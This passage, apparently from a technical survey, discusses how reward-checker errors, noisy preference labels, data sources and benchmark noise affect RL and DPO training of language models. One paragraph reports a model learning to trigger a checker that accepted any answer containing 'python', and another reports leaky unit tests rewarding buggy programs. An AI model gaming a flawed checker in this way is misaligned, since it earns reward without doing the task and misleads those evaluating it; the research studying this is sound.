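where $q$ is the share of answers the checker accepts. Suppose all the errors are of one kind, so that the checker either rejects 70% of correct answers or accepts 70% of wrong ones. At a 20% success rate, $q$ is 0.06 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, and the difference in advantage is 1.26 and 0.70. At an 80% success rate the two figures swap. The usual conclusion that accepting wrong answers does more harm may therefore hold only for models that usually fail, at least when the errors are random.

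The base model also affects how well training tolerates label errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with clean rewards and still reached 72.0% when the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Researchers who test only Qwen could easily conclude that label errors hardly matter.

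A checker's errors can be much more harmful when they depend on how an answer is written, because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the survey, used a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Penalties don't protect against this when the model trains on fresh answers, because of the on-policy identity.

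Many natural errors are milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied three model families trained with unit tests that let some wrong programs pass. Close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow during training. The leaky tests had a negligible effect on held-out accuracy.

Preference pairs behave differently because a single label covers both answers. Reversing it puts the worse answer on the preferred side and the better one on the rejected side, so both sides receive the same number of errors. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Even if a judge makes more errors when the better answer appears second, training on score differences is equivalent to training with one blended error rate. For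 example, if the better answer comes first in 80% of pairs, and the judge mislabels none of those and half of the rest, the blended rate is 10%.

For DPO, the effect of random reversals follows from the gradient. Let $m$ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the truly better and worse answers, and $\eta$ the share of reversed labels. The average coefficient on both answers changes from $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ to

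$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(-m) - \eta\big).$$

When 10% of preference labels are reversed, DPO's first update is 80% as large as with clean labels. The implicit reward gap between preferred and rejected answers stops growing on average at $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, whereas with clean labels it would keep growing. Moderate label noise can therefore limit how far DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, and two datasets with different error rates could show different amounts of likelihood displacement under the same loss. This holds only if the model treats similar pairs alike, because a model that memorises each pair will also learn the reversed ones.

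Real labeling errors are also more common when two answers are close in quality. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, derive the resulting bias in the gradient and propose lower weights for the tokens most likely to be affected. They argue that even a correct label can be wrong for some tokens, because a rejected answer can contain sound passages and a preferred one can contain errors.

### Where the answers come from

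Two papers from 2024 argued that the value of bad examples depends on their source. One of them, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar et al.), compared reinforcement learning, contrastive losses such as DPO and plain likelihood training on toy problems and language models. Methods that sampled from the current model or included negative updates generally did better than likelihood training on fixed data. The advantage was largest when the starting model rarely gave the best answers. Training on good examples alone shifts probability towards them slowly, while negative updates also lower the probability of the answers the model currently favours.

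Later work supports the finding but narrows it. When Pan and colleagues put the model's own answers into just 10% of their preference pairs, the AlpacaEval score rose by almost five points. This fits the analysis of single updates, which found that penalties are most useful on likely mistakes. But drawing new rejected examples from the current model while keeping the preferred ones fixed doesn't always make penalties more useful, because when $\beta$ is small, DPO then behaves much like fine-tuning on the preferred examples. The benefit of fresh data is clearer when a judge compares two of the model's own answers, because the preferred answers then improve along with the model.

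In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold*, Setlur and colleagues found that training only on correct synthetic solutions to maths problems helped, but could also teach the model steps that appeared in correct solutions without contributing to them. Adding incorrect solutions worked about as well as using eight times as much synthetic data. To get this gain, the researchers had to estimate how much each step changed the chance of reaching the right answer, so that training penalised the harmful steps rather than the whole solution.

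Zhu and colleagues' later negative-only runs worked even though they penalised whole attempts. The two results are compatible because the later runs used the model's own recent attempts, on which the updates to harmless steps mostly average out. With a fixed collection of solutions, those updates may not average out, so identifying the harmful step matters more. A study that penalises whole solutions from another model may therefore find negative examples useless, even when the same solutions would help if they were marked step by step.

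### Test size, random seeds and the choice of k

Researchers draw conclusions from many differences that are no larger than chance would produce. If a model gives one answer per problem, the standard error of its accuracy $s$ on $n$ problems is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$.

| Test | Problems | Typical accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 75% | 1.9 points |
| AMC | 83 | 60% | 5.4 points |
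| AIME, one year | 30 | 10% | 5.5 points |

Averaging over many answers per problem reduces the part of this error that comes from sampling answers, but thirty problems are still a small sample of mathematics. Comparing two models on the same problems helps because only the problems on which they differ matter. Even then, if one model solves five problems that the other misses, and misses none that the other solves, a split that one-sided would occur by chance 6% of the time. The probability falls below the usual 5% threshold only with six such problems, or 20 points on AIME. Negative-only training beat positive-only training by three problems at pass@256 on AIME 2025.

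Results also vary between runs of the same experiment. Mao and colleagues repeated their random-reward experiment 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and stored answers. In one combination, accuracy started at 13.5% and the best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. The best run alone accounts for 4.2 of those points, and the other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. A researcher who had trained only once would probably have concluded that random rewards do nothing, while reporting only the best of the 16 runs would have made them look highly effective. Training with informative rewards may vary less, but Gupta and Joshi note that several central results on checker errors come from a single random seed. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so a result repeated in several papers hasn't always been tested on a different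 kind of model.

The choice of $k$ can reverse a ranking even without noise, as Zhu and colleagues' and Xu and colleagues' results showed. Large values of $k$ also give credit for guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right 0.1% of the time. Its expected pass@256 would be

$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 23\%.$$

A language model that can rule out most possible answers has a better chance of guessing the right one without solving the problem. Training that keeps answers varied, as negative-only training often does, can therefore raise pass@256 by preserving either rare correct methods or a wider spread of guesses. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking the reasoning in the successful answers, or by using problems whose answers are hard to guess. Lucky guesses are less likely to pass programming tests, so Xu and colleagues'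 large gains at pass@512 are stronger evidence of useful diversity than a few more correct answers on AIME.
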